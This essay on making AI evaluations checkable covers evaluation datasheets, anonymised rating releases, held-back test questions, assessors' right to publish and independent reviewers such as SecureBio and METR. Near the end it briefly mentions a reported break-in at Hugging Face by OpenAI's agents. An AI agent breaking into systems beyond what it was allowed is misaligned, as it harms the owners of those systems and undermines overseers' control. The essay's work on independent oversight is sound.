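Human evaluations are easier to repeat when the original researchers keep good records and assist. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes one such case, a repeated evaluation of software that finds errors in machine translations. The new results broadly supported the original conclusions, although a few differed by more than chance would explain.

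Outsiders often can't check a study because nobody wrote down the wording of the question, or because the student who ran it has left and doesn't answer email. Commercial evaluations must lose information in the same ways, and probably in others. The developer may hold the scores while a vendor holds the recruitment records and a staffing agency knows who did the work. Raters on a platform such as Outlier aren't allowed to keep notes. Even a developer that wanted to disclose everything about last year's evaluation might be unable to.

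### Writing the method down

The easiest remedy is a standard form, such as *The human evaluation datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a template for recording how people judged the output of language software. It covers the number and type of evaluators, how the organiser recruited and trained them, whether they were paid, the exact question they answered and how the organiser measured their agreement. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes standardised reporting for evaluations more generally.

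A completed datasheet would fill most of the "missing" rows in the table above. Filling it in takes a few hours during the project, and much longer if the details have to be reconstructed later. Most of the answers would tell a competitor very little, for example that 14 cardiologists with at least five years of practice each spent six hours rating replies at $150 an hour. The wording of the instructions is more sensitive because it can reveal what the developer wants its next product to do, and a full rubric may have taken thousands of hours to write. A developer could publish the general instructions and two or three sample criteria, and give the rest to a reviewer.

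The form's accuracy depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. Each form describes only one evaluation, so readers can't learn from it whether the developer ran others with disappointing results and did not publish them.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?* to a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government evaluators. The guidance recommends disclosing as much as possible by default, including the purpose of the evaluation, the model version and settings, the instruction rubric given to human evaluators, and any relationship with the developer. It also recommends reporting a margin of error for almost every result.

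For expert ratings, the guidance recommends disclosing the evaluators' rubric but omits their number, their qualifications, how they were chosen and how far they agreed. A developer could follow every recommendation and still leave readers unable to tell whether the raters were cardiologists or first-year students. The datasheet covers these points better.

The most useful idea in the guidance is to disclose different amounts to different audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, governments and designated evaluators can see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the details of any weakness so it can fix the problem. In the case of OpenAI's red teaming of ChatGPT agent, the public would learn how many of the 179 submissions exceeded the company's risk thresholds. A government institute would read the submissions themselves, which would not be published.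 AAIMES Network also suggests describing how a dangerous dataset was made and checked, perhaps with harmless artificial examples, when the data itself must stay secret.

### Releasing the ratings without the names

A datasheet reports how much the raters agreed, but outsiders need the individual ratings to calculate agreement themselves, try a different statistic, or notice that one physician in five gave a score of 1.

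Outside researchers Borgohain and Mariathas used HealthBench's public verdicts to investigate why physicians disagreed. HealthBench wasn't a pre-release test, but a developer could publish the same kind of data from its pre-release tests after launch, with a row for each rating and columns for the rater's ID code, the task, the criterion and the verdict.

The main risk of disclosure is to the raters. Few people have worked with a given family of viruses, and in a panel of seven, a specialty and a country may be enough to identify someone. A rater who scored the client's model harshly might not want the vendor's other clients to know. Omitting her specialty protects her, but readers want that information, and the HealthBench researchers had to guess it.

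The model's outputs are harder to release than the scores because they may quote a user's private message or explain something dangerous, and they reveal how a secret checkpoint behaves. With the scores alone, a reader could still recalculate the average with and without the excluded raters, but could not judge whether any particular rating was fair.

### Keeping part of the test back

If a developer has seen the questions, a high score may reflect practice. An independent organisation can check for this by keeping some questions private and comparing the model's scores on the private and shared questions. SecureBio regularly does this with its biology tests. It also hides marker text in its questions, which makes it possible to search for leaked copies.

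The held-back set must be large enough to reveal whether the developer had an advantage. Suppose a model solves 80% of 250 problems that the developer has seen and 60% of 50 that it hasn't. The gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the model instead solves 72% of the held-back problems, the gap is 8 points with a margin of about 13, so it could be chance. FrontierMath's 50 held-back problems can therefore reveal a large advantage but not a small one. OpenAI also receives the text of those 50 problems, though not the solutions, and has the resources to have someone solve them.

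AAIMES Network concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test reduces the risk substantially, because developers can generate endless practice questions from whatever is public. But outsiders can't check the withheld questions for mistakes. FutureHouse could challenge the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. The errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems came to light only when the group that held the problems checked them. A withheld test therefore needs a second set of experts, bound to secrecy, to check its answers.

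For expert ratings, the organiser can publish the rubrics for a sample of prompts and keep the rest private for use at later checkpoints. This exposes only a few expensive rubrics to competitors and leaves the test usable.

### Publishing once the model is out

OpenAI's published contract terms let it approve assessors' text before publication and set no deadline for its answer. A contract could instead give the assessor the right to publish its findings once the model had been on sale for a set time, say 60 days, and let the developer object only to specific passages. Z.ai already has a similar rule.

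Giving assessors the right to publish their findings would do more than any other remedy to reduce selective reporting, because unfavourable results would come out along with favourable ones. The right has to cover the checkpoints that the assessor tested. Otherwise the developer can release a slightly different version and keep the findings secret because they concern a model that the public never got.

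Developers have good reason to keep secret any way around their safeguards that they haven't yet fixed, but an assessor could report that one exists without describing the method. A larger problem may be that developers who can no longer control what assessors publish will invite fewer of them, or more agreeable ones. They are free to do this because most outside testing is voluntary. The right to publish would also be of little use to an individual rater who has no notes and never learned which model she was rating.

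Researchers who test the released product themselves can lose their accounts or face legal action if they find a flaw. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers fully protected independent evaluators, and that terms of service often prohibited the research. The brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith, which software companies commonly give to people who look for security holes. With that protection, a group of physicians could repeat a developer's evaluation on the public model and check whether the developer's claims hold for the product on sale, but they still couldn't show what the original raters had said before launch.

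### Independent reviewers

Some information will never be suitable for publication, so readers need someone they trust to examine it for them. SecureBio has published the terms on which it does this. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and writes its own public reports. Some companies pay its testing costs, but it discloses this funding and never accepts it on condition of a particular result. Developers see a report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio must state in the report whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions.

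These are good terms, and the last one is especially valuable because it lets outsiders know that a gap exists. But they are promises by one side, and outsiders don't know whether SecureBio signed OpenAI's published contract terms or something better. SecureBio reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't train for individual tasks. This means the public has to trust its averages much as it would trust a developer's.

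In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR is to examine material that the company considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to release, and publish its conclusions and evidence. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Critics doubt that this is independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and no power over Anthropic that the company can't take away. The point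 about power seems the strongest, since it would hold even if METR's staff had no ties to Anthropic. METR has, however, disagreed with the company in published reviews, on matters where criticism must have been unwelcome, which is evidence against the charge of friendliness.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own view and readers can depend less on anyone's character. If evaluators publish only a verdict, Cotra argues, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a feeble one, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra adds that fuller disclosure would let other companies copy whatever safety practices turned out to work. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and admits that METR falls short of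 the ideal. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had an appendix on methods but did not include the prompts or code that its investigators used.

Deep access can expose a developer's secrets, and supervising visitors takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out details of its design, and that an evaluator who visits several companies may unintentionally carry one company's know-how to the next. Other industries manage such risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a single staff contact for auditors. AI developers have often limited the risks and the staff time by keeping visits short. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

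A review of expert ratings could be much less intrusive than this. The reviewer would need the rating files, the rubrics, the saved outputs and a list of every evaluation the developer ran, but no access to the model's internals. New experts could then rate a random sample of 100 saved outputs without knowing the first scores. At GDPval's pace of roughly an hour for each comparison, this would take about 100 hours of professional time. The review would still be possible if the checkpoint had been deleted.
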